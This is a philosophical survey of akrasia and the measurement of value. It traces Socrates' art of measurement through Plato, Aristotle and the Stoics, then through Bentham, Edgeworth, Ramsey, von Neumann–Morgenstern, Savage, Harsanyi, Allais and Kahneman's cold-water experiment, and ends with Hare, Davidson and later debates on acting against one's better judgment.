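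One part of the drinker can now measure the evening at −4 while another still takes it for +2, and working out the −4 more precisely won't change the +2. The measuring part also has to be in charge, and Plato expects upbringing to achieve that. He compares educating soldiers to dyeing wool, because it should fix their beliefs about what to fear so firmly that pleasure, pain and fear cannot wash them out (430a–b). He also thinks that training from youth can rid most people of appetites for more than a plain and healthy diet (559a–c).

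### Whether the two dialogues conflict

Many scholars conclude that Plato changed his mind, or that he was rejecting a view held by the historical Socrates. Wilburn sees far more continuity, since in both dialogues desire leads people astray by changing what they think. The dialogues are also compatible if the *Protagoras* denies only that passion can overcome *knowledge*, because the conflicted people in the *Republic* lack the art of measurement. A difficulty for this reading is that *Protagoras* 358b–d extends the denial to mere belief.

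In *Planning for Pleasure*, Katharine O'Reilly (2019) argues that Plato's view develops without reversing. He first looks for an objective standard for measuring pleasures, she argues, and later concentrates on how people can get into a position to judge them accurately. On her reading, Book IX of the *Republic* describes one obstacle, which is that what comes before an experience can make it falsely seem pleasant or painful. Someone recovering from an illness, for example, may mistake the mere absence of pain for a great pleasure. An art of measurement would therefore have to correct for more than distance in time.

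The Republic is easiest to reconcile with the Protagoras in Book VIII, where the young man's judgment plainly changes. Book X is the hardest to reconcile, because the contrary opinion persists alongside the result of the measurement. The bereaved man does things in private that he would be ashamed to let others see (604a), which comes close to akrasia. But Plato doesn't say what the man thinks best while he is doing them, so even this passage doesn't clearly contradict the Protagoras.

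### Aristotle on having and using knowledge

Aristotle, in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (trans. W. D. Ross), objects that Socrates' denial of akrasia "plainly contradicts the observed facts". He asks what kind of ignorance could make people act badly, since the akratic man doesn't think he ought to act that way before the passion comes over him. Aristotle also dismisses the suggestion that such people have only opinions, not knowledge, because some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know.

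Aristotle begins his solution by distinguishing two senses of "know", having knowledge and using it. A doctor eating dinner knows the right dose of a drug although she isn't thinking about it. Aristotle says it would be strange for someone to act against knowledge he was using, but not against knowledge he had but wasn't using.

Aristotle then distinguishes two kinds of premise in practical reasoning. A universal premise states a rule, such as that dry food is good for everyone, and a particular premise applies the rule to a case, such as that this food is dry. Someone can be certain of the rule but won't act on it unless he also uses the particular premise, because every action concerns some particular thing. A drinker may know that a third glass ruins the next morning without attending to the fact that this glass is her third.

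Aristotle thinks that action follows at once when both premises are active. A man who believes that he should taste everything sweet, and that this is sweet, must taste it unless something prevents him. This leaves no gap between completed reasoning and action, which is close to what Socrates needed. Akrasia must therefore involve reasoning that is somehow incomplete. Aristotle describes a man who accepts a rule against tasting something but also thinks that sweet things are pleasant and sees that this is sweet. Appetite, which can move the body, leads him to taste it. His appetite opposes the rule, but neither of his thoughts about sweetness contradicts it.

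Aristotle argues that saying the right words doesn't prove that a person is using his knowledge, so Sam may not be using his when he says, as he drinks, that it would be best to abstain. Drunk men recite verses by the philosopher Empedocles, beginners string together the phrases of a science they don't yet understand, and actors speak lines they don't mean. Anger and sexual desire visibly alter the body, so a person overcome by them has his knowledge only in the way that someone asleep, mad or drunk has it.

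Aristotle then concedes that the position Socrates wanted to establish "actually seems to result". On his account, passion disturbs only the perception of the particular thing and doesn't overpower knowledge in the strict sense, which concerns universals. The concession is partial because Aristotle's akratic, who acts against his own better judgment, need not have misjudged the size of any pleasure or pain. He has the right rule but fails to apply it to the glass in his hand, and improving the rule would not make him apply it.

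Lightbody (2023), in *On Becoming Fearful Quickly*, reports two main interpretations of the comparison with drunkenness. Amélie Rorty takes the akratic to be generally befuddled, while Terence Irwin favours a "particularist" reading. General befuddlement fits a man in a rage much better than it fits Sam, who understands his friend's question and answers sensibly. On the particularist reading, Sam fails only to grasp that he should refuse *this* glass, yet he appears to have said exactly that. Aristotle can discount Sam's words, but he gives no test for telling empty recitation from sincere judgment.

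### Trained character and a doubt about the common scale

Aristotle contrasts the akratic with the self-indulgent man, who believes that he should always pursue the pleasure in front of him. In *Incontinence compared with vice and virtue*, a translation published by Toronto Metropolitan University, Aristotle concludes that the self-indulgent man feels no remorse and is incurable, while the akratic regrets what he does and can recover. He compares vice to a chronic disease and akrasia to epilepsy, which comes in fits. Earlier, he suggests that the self-indulgent man might be easier to cure, since an argument could change his mind. The akratic already accepts the argument, and Aristotle quotes a proverb about having nothing to wash water down with when water itself chokes you.

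Aristotle calls a man continent if he has bad appetites but resists them. The temperate man has no excessive appetites to resist. Both might measure the evening at −4 and stay at home, but only the temperate man would do so without a struggle. Aristotle's practically wise person is skilled in calculating, but he also acts on what he knows and has the virtues of character. In Book VI, Aristotle explains that virtue makes a person's aim right and practical wisdom finds the way to it. Vice distorts the aim, so a person needs good habits even to know what to measure.

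The *Magna Moralia*, traditionally attributed to Aristotle, objects that Socrates turned the virtues into sciences and so did away with passion and character. Lightbody thinks Socrates says more about character than this objection allows. Aristotle compares the akratic to people who get drunk quickly on little wine, and Lightbody finds a similar figure in Plato's *Meno*, a person he takes to be a coward, quickly frightened by little danger. On his reading, each bad choice makes the coward exaggerate threats a little more, until he can no longer measure them at all. This adds habit to Socrates' account, but the error is still one of judgment.

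In *Politics* III.12, while discussing political office, Aristotle doubts that all goods share one measure. If superiority in any good gave a claim to office, he argues, height would count. A large enough advantage in height could then outweigh some advantage in virtue, a smaller one would exactly equal it, and every good would be comparable with every other, which he considers impossible. He thinks the best flutes should go to the best flute-player, even if someone else's advantage in birth or beauty is greater than the player's advantage in skill. The flute example shows that some goods are irrelevant to some decisions, which a weighted sum can represent by giving them a weight of zero. It doesn't show that two goods relevant to the same decision, such as a friend's farewell and a clear head, lack a common measure.

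### The Stoics and Medea

The Stoics reject Plato's divided soul. According to an account in the Gifford Archives, Chrysippus, the third head of the school, held that the soul's command centre has no parts, only the powers of appearance, impulse, assent and reason. It may appear to the drinker that she should have another glass, but she has an impulse to drink if and only if she assents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Philosophy of Mind* notes that the Stoics analysed experience by its propositional structure, so a person can accept or reject an appearance as she would a statement.

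Euripides' Medea looks like a counterexample to the claim that measuring outcomes accurately is enough to act well. She is about to kill her children to punish their father, Jason, for leaving her. She says she understands what evil she is going to do, but that her anger is stronger than her deliberations. *Crisippo e le citazioni poetiche* describes how Chrysippus quoted these lines to explain akrasia. The lines are awkward for Plato too. Shorey remarks in his notes to the *Republic* that Plato would not accept their psychology, since he holds that spirit sides with reason unless a bad upbringing has corrupted it.

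The Stoics explain Medea's conflict as an oscillation too rapid for her to notice. She assents to revenge, then to sparing the children, then to revenge again, and experiences the alternation as a conflict. This explanation avoids Plato's argument, because his principle forbids opposites only *at the same time*. It also fits the way Medea speaks, sometimes of the good of revenge and sometimes of its horror. The Gifford Archives account adds that Agamemnon, by contrast, is not shown having opposed thoughts of this kind.

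The theory's main weakness is the speed of the oscillation. If nobody can notice the changes, a report of steady judgment from Medea or Sam can't count as evidence against them. Chrysippus had a second explanation of why people feel out of control, which doesn't depend on oscillation. He compared emotion to running. A walker can stop when he likes, but a runner's legs carry him on after he has decided to stop. Similarly, someone in the grip of emotion may reach the correct judgment too late to prevent the act.

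At least one Stoic, Posidonius, may have found all this insufficient. The physician Galen says that Posidonius accepted a lasting non-rational aspect of the soul, but Harriman (2022) cautions in *Posidonius' Two Systems* that scholars dispute Galen's reliability.

### Measurement, training or assent

Suppose that at seven o'clock the drinker correctly rates the evening at −4, but at nine she goes out. Socrates would say that the evening came to look better than it was, and that a firm enough art of measurement would have kept her at home. The Stoics would also find a mistake in what she accepted at nine. They hold that only virtue is good, so they would say she was wrong to accept that the pleasure was a good at all, and they wouldn't ask her to weigh it more carefully against the pain. Medea similarly made the mistake of thinking revenge worth having, and estimating its value more exactly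 would not have helped her.

Plato and Aristotle would start years earlier, with the habits that made the invitation so attractive. Plato would train her appetite to obey even when the evening still looks like +2. Aristotle hopes for an appetite that doesn't oppose her judgment at all, so that nothing distracts her from seeing that she should refuse this glass. Neither remedy is much use to an adult with her coat on at nine o'clock, but she could still measure again or withhold her assent.

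On the traditional reading of the *Republic*, she might judge correctly all evening and still go out. Aristotle, however, denies that she fully uses her knowledge of the particular case, and the Stoics hold that she has assented to going, at least for the moment.

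## From Bentham to Savage: how outcomes were put on one scale

Socrates put off explaining what kind of art the art of measurement is. In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described in some detail how to measure pleasures and pains. He was writing for legislators, who in his view use these as tools and so need to know their value. By the 1950s economists and mathematicians had a far more exact scale, but it measured preferences rather than pleasures.

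### Bentham's seven circumstances

In chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham begins with a single person's pleasure or pain. Its value depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Two more circumstances are *fecundity*, the chance that more of the same kind will follow, and *purity*, the chance that the opposite kind won't. Bentham remarks that these two strictly belong to the act that produces the pleasure or pain, not to the feeling itself. The seventh circumstance, *extent*, is the number of people who feel the pleasure or pain.

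To judge an act, Bentham adds up all the pleasures it brings one person, both immediate and later, and subtracts all the pains. He repeats this for everyone whose interests are at stake and adds up the balances. The drinker's 6 units of pleasure are impure, because 10 units of pain follow, and her balance is −4. If her singing on the way home causes a neighbour 3 units of pain, the balance for the two of them is −7.

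Socrates held that near and distant pleasures differ only in amount, whereas Bentham counts nearness as making a pleasure more valuable. He points out that people pay less for an estate they will come into later. But the risk that a buyer will die before then could explain the lower price, and Bentham already counts that risk under certainty. He also doesn't say how much nearness should count, so we can't use his list to judge whether the drinker gives tomorrow too little weight by giving it half.

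Bentham did not expect anyone to carry out the full procedure before every moral judgment or every vote on a law. He thought people could keep it in view, and that their reasoning would be more exact the closer it came to the procedure. He also claimed that people already reason this way when they see their interests clearly. His own example does not support this well, since he admits that people who value an estate never think about the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it. Intensity is also what most needs a unit in his procedure, and he supplies none. Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham also does not justify adding one person's total to another's.

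John Stuart Mill, who had grown up with Bentham's ideas, objected in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. His test was to ask people who know two pleasures well. If they would not give up one for any quantity of the other, it is the higher pleasure. Suppose conversation with a friend is higher than wine in this sense. If the conversation scores 1,000 and each glass of wine scores 1, then 1,001 glasses outweigh it, and a higher score for the conversation only raises the number of glasses needed. Simple addition on one scale therefore can't represent Mill's view. Mill also relied on what experienced judges prefer, without measuring what they feel, and later theorists built their whole scale on preferences.

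### A unit of pleasure and a machine to count it

The economist William Stanley Jevons, in *The theory of political economy*, copied Bentham's first four circumstances into his chapter on pleasure and pain. He treated pleasure as a quantity with two dimensions, intensity and time, but denied that anyone could compare the pleasures of different people. Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), thought that comparing different people's pleasures was no harder in principle than comparing one person's own, and he proposed a unit for both comparisons.

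Edgeworth's unit is the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He argued that all such increases are equal. If someone preferred one increase to another, the preferred one would have to be more pleasant, but then it would contain at least two noticeable steps and would not be the smallest. He admitted that this is not a proof, and compared it to the rule in probability that cases we cannot tell apart count as equally likely.

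Edgeworth then imagined a machine, the *hedonimeter*, that continuously registers how much pleasure a person feels. The reading might stay near zero for hours and then briefly shoot up. If the readings are plotted against time, the height of the curve gives the intensity of pleasure at each moment, and the area under it gives the person's total happiness over the period. Edgeworth would add up these areas to get the happiness of a population. He conceded that we only infer what other people feel, but thought that a large number of rough measurements could make up for this.

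In Edgeworth's measure, a unit of pleasure felt tomorrow counts as much as one felt tonight. He knew that people don't treat them as equal, and he attributed this to "imperfect intelligence", which evolution might eventually correct. On this point he agrees with Socrates and disagrees with Bentham.

The unit also has the odd consequence that people who notice finer differences in enjoyment have a larger measured range of it. If a wine taster can distinguish twenty levels of enjoyment where the drinker notices only five, the taster's range contains four times as many units. Edgeworth accepted a similar idea. He thought that some people have more capacity for pleasure than others, and that the greatest total might require giving them more to enjoy, as an engineer might send more fuel to the more efficient engines.

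### Rankings without amounts

Many economists, following Vilfredo Pareto, decided they could do without a hedonimeter. To predict what someone would buy, they needed to know only how she ranked the things she could afford. Suppose the drinker ranks an evening without a hangover above staying at home, and staying at home above an evening with a hangover. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. The economics textbook *Utility Theory* explains that people need only behave *as if* they had a utility function, so someone who denies having one does not refute the theory.

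Rankings are not enough when the outcome is uncertain. If the chance of a hangover is one half, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 give the evening an average of 2, the same as home, while 100, 2 and 1 give it 50.5. Both sets of numbers fit the same ranking, so the drinker also needs to know how large the gaps between outcomes are. Theorists found that they could work out the gaps from her ranking if it included gambles.

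The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to put outcomes on one scale in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". His main subject was degrees of belief. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, explains that Ramsey thought the idea of a partial belief would be indefinite unless there was a way, at least in principle, to measure it. He needed a scale of value to measure belief, and he derived both measures from choices between gambles.

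Ramsey starts with a proposition that the subject doesn't care about in itself, such as whether a stranger's coin landed heads. Suppose she prefers wine to beer but is indifferent between "wine if heads, beer if tails" and "beer if heads, wine if tails". She must then think heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey can now use the coin to compare gaps between any outcomes A, B, C and D. If she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", then

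u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), and so u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

Once he has her utilities, he can measure her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives her A if it rains and C if it doesn't, her degree of belief in rain is the gap in utility between B and C divided by the gap between A and C.

Ramsey's method depends on propositions that the subject doesn't care about. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* gives a theorem that doesn't need them. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up his own psychological reading of probability and treated it as a condition of consistency on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

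### The four axioms

John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, took probabilities as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they understood them as objective chances, such as those of a fair roulette wheel. Their theorem sets conditions on a person's preferences between gambles, which the AI researcher Abram Demski lists as four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
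- **Transitivity:** if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if she likes A at least as much as B, she still does when the same chance of the same third thing accompanies each of them, and vice versa.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, including completeness and continuity, we can assign a number to every outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Critics of these two axioms doubt that people can rank all goods or trade them off against one another, as Mill's higher pleasures already suggest.

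An interviewer can find the numbers by asking about gambles. Suppose the drinker's best outcome is the evening without a hangover, which gets 1, and her worst is the evening with a hangover, which gets 0. She could also watch a film with a neighbour. The interviewer offers her a gamble between the best and the worst outcomes and adjusts the odds until she finds it exactly as good as the film. If this happens at a 0.7 chance of the best and a 0.3 chance of the worst, the film scores

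u(film) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The interviewer chose 0 and 1 for convenience. The drinker's original scale ran from −4 for the worst outcome to 6 for the best, a range of 10, so the film scores −4 + 10 × 0.7 = 3 on that scale. A night at home, which scored 0 on the original scale, scores 0.4 on the interviewer's. Neither scale is more correct. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number a and then adding the same number b changes every gamble's average utility from EU to a × EU + b, so the order of the gambles stays the same.

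Temperature works similarly. A day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C, because the same days are 68°F and 50°F. But the step from 10°C to 20°C is twice the step from 20°C to 25°C on either scale. We can likewise compare gaps between utilities, but the zero and unit of the new scale are arbitrary. Bentham's zero, by contrast, separated a balance of pleasure from a balance of pain, and Edgeworth's unit also had a meaning.

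The film's 0.7 is also ambiguous. The drinker may enjoy films nearly as much as parties, or she may enjoy them much less but dislike taking risks. The interviewer learns only how highly she values the film when the alternative is a gamble.

### Savage's probabilities

Outside games of chance, people seldom know the objective probabilities. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage therefore published a theory that derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* treats it as the canonical theory of choice. According to Zappia, Savage credited the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti with standing alone against statisticians who accepted only probabilities based on observed frequencies. Savage wanted to start from plausible assumptions about how a "reasonable" person acts under uncertainty and use them to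 derive the probabilities of events.

Suppose the drinker would rather bet on waking with a hangover than on rain, when both bets win the same prize. Savage infers that she thinks a hangover more probable than rain. To get a number, he can compare the hangover bet with a bet on a draw from 100 numbered tickets. If she is indifferent between the hangover bet and one that wins the same prize when the ticket drawn is numbered 1 to 80, her probability of a hangover is 0.8.

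The inference assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whichever bet she wins. If the prize is champagne, she may avoid betting on a hangover because she couldn't enjoy the champagne if she won, and her probability of a hangover will look lower than it is. Savage's axioms also do not require her probabilities to match the facts.

### Harsanyi's sum and its missing weights

Bentham assumed that the good of a community is the sum of its members' good, and the economist John Harsanyi later tried to prove it. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi accepted that Pareto's followers had discredited the old idea of summing "intuitively measurable" utilities, and he used von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities instead.

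Harsanyi imagines an observer who ranks policies, and lotteries over policies, for a whole society. His theorem assumes that each person's preferences obey the expected-utility axioms and that the observer's do too. It also assumes that the observer ranks one option above another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, and is indifferent between them if everyone is. It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

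A coin toss between two policies shows why the observer's utility must be a sum of everyone else's. Everyone, including the observer, obeys the axioms, so each person's utility for the toss is the average of their utilities for the two policies. The observer is indifferent whenever everyone else is, so his utility depends only on theirs. The rule that derives his utility from theirs must therefore turn their averages into his average for every such toss, and only a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, does that.

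The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose the drinker could hold the party at home. On scales from 0 to 1, this would raise her utility from 0.4 to 0.7 and lower her neighbour's from 0.9 to 0.5. The sum falls by 0.1, so the party seems to be a bad idea. But her scale has no natural unit, and doubled numbers would represent her preferences just as well. Her gain is then 0.6 and the sum rises by 0.2. Neither person's choices between gambles determine how her units compare with her neighbour's, so someone has to decide. Greaves accepts this objection and concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

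Some critics reject the premises. The economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that an observer who obeys independence sees no advantage in tossing a coin for a benefit that only one of two equally deserving people can have. The average of two equally good results is no better than either, so the observer gives no weight to the fairness of the procedure. Harsanyi's defenders can count that fairness as part of the outcome, but the theorem then no longer derives the observer's ranking from individual utilities alone.

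Amartya Sen questioned whether the sum has anything to do with well-being. Economists had acclaimed Harsanyi's theorems as pathbreaking before Sen criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018). Suppose a person's three outcomes score 0, 0.25 and 1 on the gambling scale. The square roots of these scores, 0, 0.5 and 1, keep the same order, and Sen could say that the square roots measure her real well-being. The middle outcome would then be halfway between the others in well-being, even though she would trade it for a gamble with a 0.25 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. In that case, adding up people's scores on the gambling scale would not give their total well-being.

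Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that words such as "well-being" were never exact enough to pick out one of these scales. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning rather than confusing two quantities. Her reply works against someone who has no other way of comparing gaps in well-being. But Edgeworth had at least described another way, because he could have read the gaps off the hedonimeter.

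### Choices as the standard

Bentham could tell the drinker who goes out that she has made a mistake, because she has chosen −4 over 0. An economist who derives the drinker's utilities from her choices can't tell her this, since the economist gives going out a higher number than staying home only because she chose it. The economist may then use the number to predict what she will do next Friday, but not as evidence that going out was good or bad for her.

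Her choices can still be inconsistent. If she prefers wine to beer, beer to cider, and cider to wine, she violates transitivity, and no set of utilities fits her preferences. At least one of these preferences has to change, but transitivity doesn't determine which. She would be consistent, though, if she chose a hangover over a clear head in every gamble.

Greaves avoids the difficulty by starting from a ranking of how *good* outcomes and gambles are for a person, whatever the person chooses. The same theorem then yields a measure of goodness, and a person can choose an option that is worse by that measure. But someone must first know which gambles are better for the person, which is much of what Socrates wanted people to find out through the art of measurement.

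### Allais and the value of certainty

According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's provide the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility. These arguments are only as good as the axioms, and the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that casts doubt on independence. Savage discusses a version of them in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and suggests imagining a lottery with 100 tickets:

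| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose A over B, since A makes them rich for certain. Offered C or D, they choose D, since both will probably pay nothing and D has the much larger prize. No utilities can fit both choices. Because the scale has no natural zero, we can set the utility of winning nothing at 0. Preferring A to B then means

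u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2,500,000) + 0.89 × u(500,000)

which simplifies to 0.11 × u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2,500,000). Preferring D to C means exactly the reverse.

Savage admitted that he had first chosen A and D himself. He then reasoned that if one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, his choice in either pair makes no difference, so he should think only about tickets 1 to 11. For those tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. He found that he preferred $500,000 to a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000, switched from D to C, and felt that he had corrected an error.

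His reply shows that someone can detect a mistake without measuring any pleasure. But another person could do the same exercise and switch from A to B, or refuse to switch at all. If she chooses B and ticket 1 comes up, she gets nothing when she could have been rich for certain, and she may find this much worse than getting nothing after choosing D. So tickets 12 to 100 seem relevant after all, because they determine whether A was a sure thing.

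Defenders of independence can answer that "nothing, with bitter regret" and "nothing" are different outcomes, so A and D no longer conflict. This is reasonable if she really would feel the regret. But if a theorist may add a feeling to an outcome whenever a choice conflicts with the axiom, no choice could count against it. The theorist needs evidence of what people feel that doesn't come from their choices.

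### More pain preferred to less

Psychologists returned to Edgeworth's project of recording experience moment by moment. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water in two trials. In one trial, the students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, they held the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to about 15°C. Most found the extra 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant. The experimenters varied which trial came first and which hand went with it. During each trial, the students turned a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14.

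The students expected a third trial and had to choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the longer one. In a second version without the dial, 24 of 37 did the same.

The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. The experimenters could judge it worse by assuming only that more time in pain makes an experience worse. They did not need to know how much worse a discomfort of 8 is than a discomfort of 6, or to compare one student with another. Average discomfort on the dial reached 8.44 after 60 seconds of the short trial and 8.34 at the same point in the long one, where it then fell by 2.65 in the last 30 seconds.

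Kahneman and colleagues had found in earlier studies that people judge a past experience largely by the average of its worst and last moments, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. If the students' worst moment came at 60 seconds, a simple average gives the short trial about 8.4 and the long trial about 7, halfway between 8.34 at 60 seconds and 5.69 at the end. Edgeworth would instead have compared the areas under the curves, and the long trial's is larger by the area under its last 30 seconds. The averaging explanation also fits the 11 students who felt little or no relief as the water warmed. They split 6 to 5 in favour of the short trial, while 17 of the other 21 chose the long one.

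On average the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but these judgments had little to do with their choices. Much like Aristotle's doctor at dinner, they had knowledge that they did not use. They were not akratic, however, because they acted on their judgment by choosing the trial they remembered as less unpleasant, and that judgment was wrong. Socrates described this kind of error, though in people looking ahead to pain rather than back at it.

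Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake because the students mentioned no advantage that would have made the extra pain worthwhile. They also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept their hand in the water. An economist who knew only the students' choices would have had to assign the longer trial the higher utility.

A student could still insist that he cares how an experience ends as well as how much pain it contains. The researchers raise a similar problem for medicine. A doctor could leave patients with a better memory of a painful procedure by adding a few minutes of milder pain at the end. The researchers expect that few patients would agree to this if the doctor explained it beforehand, but that most who had been through both versions would choose the longer one again. They doubt there is a simple answer to which preference the doctor should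 follow.

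## Acting against one's own judgment: philosophy and experiment since 1952

Sam, who keeps drinking while saying that it would be best to abstain, seems to act against a correct judgment, whereas the students who chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial acted on a mistaken one. R. M. Hare argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that nobody can act against their own judgment of what is best, and philosophers have disputed his argument ever since. Psychologists and economists have meanwhile run experiments on people who know or intend one thing and do another.

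### Hare's argument and Austin's ice cream

Hare reached nearly the same conclusion as Socrates without assuming anything about pleasure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, his argument runs as follows:

- The function of a judgment such as "I ought to stay at home" is to guide conduct.
- To guide conduct, a judgment must entail an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
- No description of the facts answers that question. Only a command to oneself does, such as "Let me stay at home."
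- Anyone who assents to a judgment must also assent to what it entails.
- Nobody sincerely assents to a command addressed to herself without carrying it out, if the time has come and she is able to.

On Hare's view, if the drinker goes out when she could have stayed at home, she did not judge that she ought to stay, whatever she says. He thought it true by the meaning of the words that people do what they think they ought to do whenever they can, so he took her action as proof of her judgment, not just good evidence of it.

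Hare explained the apparent counterexamples in two ways. First, he said some people are unable to do what they judge best. He counted Medea among them, whereas the Stoics thought she kept changing her mind. Second, he said some people use "ought" in an "inverted-commas" sense, to report what most people would say they ought to do. A drinker who says "I know I ought to stay in" while putting on her coat may only be repeating her doctor's advice.

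J. L. Austin, another Oxford philosopher, gave an example in 1956 that is hard to fit into this scheme. An ice-cream dessert at a college dinner has exactly one segment for each person. Austin is tempted to take two and does, without snatching them or wolfing them down. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he remarks. The example counts strongly against Hare's appeal to inability, because someone with an irresistible craving would hardly act with finesse. It is weaker against the inverted-commas reply, because Austin leaves open whether he is going against his own principles at all.

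Hare's argument depends mostly on its last step, that anyone who sincerely accepts an order will act on it. A recruit may accept an order to get up at five and still be in bed at six. Hare would answer that the recruit never sincerely accepted the order, but that answer assumes the step in dispute.

Hare thought the alternative was worse, because if judgments about what is best have no special connection with action, choosing what one thinks worst is no odder than judging one stone the roundest and picking up another. Michael Bratman, who invented Sam, agreed that denying any special connection goes too far, since thinking about what would be best would then bear on action no more than thinking about what would be chic. Most later philosophers have looked for a connection that allows for cases like Sam's but still explains why they are puzzling.

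### Davidson's two kinds of judgment

Donald Davidson tried to find one in 1970. He thought it "absolutely certain" that people act against their better judgment, although he admitted that nobody could prove it. The difficulty, as he saw it, is that two attractive principles seem to rule it out:

- **From wanting to doing:** if someone wants to do A more than B and believes she is free to do either, then she will do A if she intentionally does either.
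- **From judging to wanting:** if she judges that A would be better than B, she wants to do A more than B.

Together, the two principles imply that a drinker who judges it better to stay at home will stay at home, unless she neither stays nor goes out intentionally. Davidson kept both principles and argued that the akratic agent has not made the kind of judgment they concern.

Someone deliberating begins with conditional judgments. The drinker may judge that staying at home is better in light of the hangover and that going out is better in light of the company. She can accept both without contradiction because neither is a judgment about which option is better overall. She can then judge that staying at home is better in light of everything she thinks relevant. Davidson held that this judgment is still conditional, because it relates the option to a body of reasons, and she has yet to conclude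 simply that staying at home is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to the detective Hercule Poirot, who may notice that all his evidence points to Colonel Mustard without yet having concluded that Mustard is guilty.

Davidson's principles apply only to the unconditional conclusion. An akratic drinker judges that staying at home is better in light of all her reasons, but fails to conclude unconditionally that it is better, and goes out. Tenenbaum writes in *Akrasia and Irrationality* that Davidson thought she even accepts the opposite unconditional conclusion, that going out is better. She doesn't contradict herself, because the two judgments have different forms. But she violates what Davidson called the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. The company gives her a reason to go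 out, but she has none she thinks sufficient, and to that extent she can't make sense of what she is doing.

Davidson's distinction applies naturally to the drinker's total of −4. The total sums the pleasures and pains on her list, so it supports only the conditional judgment that home is better given those pleasures and pains. She can add them up correctly and still not conclude unconditionally that home is better.

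Bratman objected in 1979 that Sam has drawn the conclusion, since he says that abstaining would be best, not just that his reasons favor it. Davidson has to reply that Sam hasn't really concluded this, and the only evidence for that reply is that Sam is drinking. Hare would have cited the same evidence. Davidson's account therefore allows for one kind of weakness but rules out the kind Sam appears to show.

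A philosopher who accepts that Sam is possible has to weaken one of the two principles. Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that someone who judges an action best is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. On this version, Sam is possible but practically irrational. Correct measurement would then be enough for correct action only in people who are practically rational.

In 1977, Gary Watson accepted that people intentionally act against their judgment but denied that they do so freely. Suppose Sam could have resisted the wine. If he chose not to resist, or made too little effort because he thought more wasn't worth it, he changed his mind about what was best. If he misjudged how much effort he needed, he made an ordinary mistake. Watson concluded that Sam couldn't have resisted, and that we blame him, unlike an addict, because he failed to develop normal self-control. Smith later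 answered that the weak person has the capacity to bring his desires into line with his judgment but doesn't use it, though Watson can then ask why not.

Philosophers disagree about addiction partly for this reason. Nick Heather (2016) treats it as a special kind of akrasia, in which people repeatedly act against both their present judgment and their earlier resolutions. Edmund Henden (2016) points out that many addicts try hard enough to abstain that anyone else would succeed. We would ordinarily criticise Sam for not trying, but that criticism doesn't apply to these addicts.

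### Whether temptation needs different kinds of good

None of this explains why the worse option attracts Sam once he has seen that it is worse. David Wiggins's explanation was that the goods differ in kind, and Pasnau later said much the same about the shopper tempted by shoes. A clear head in the morning may be worth more to Sam than another glass, but nothing about the morning replaces the warmth of the wine he loses by abstaining.

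Sam must still be able to judge that the morning is worth more. Wiggins (1980), in *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire*, finds in Aristotle a way to allow this, although Aristotle denied that knowledge and money have a common measure. Aristotle needs to claim only that a person can ask which action is better from the point of view of *eudaimonia*, a good life as a whole. She can answer without measuring everything noble, useful and pleasant on one scale.

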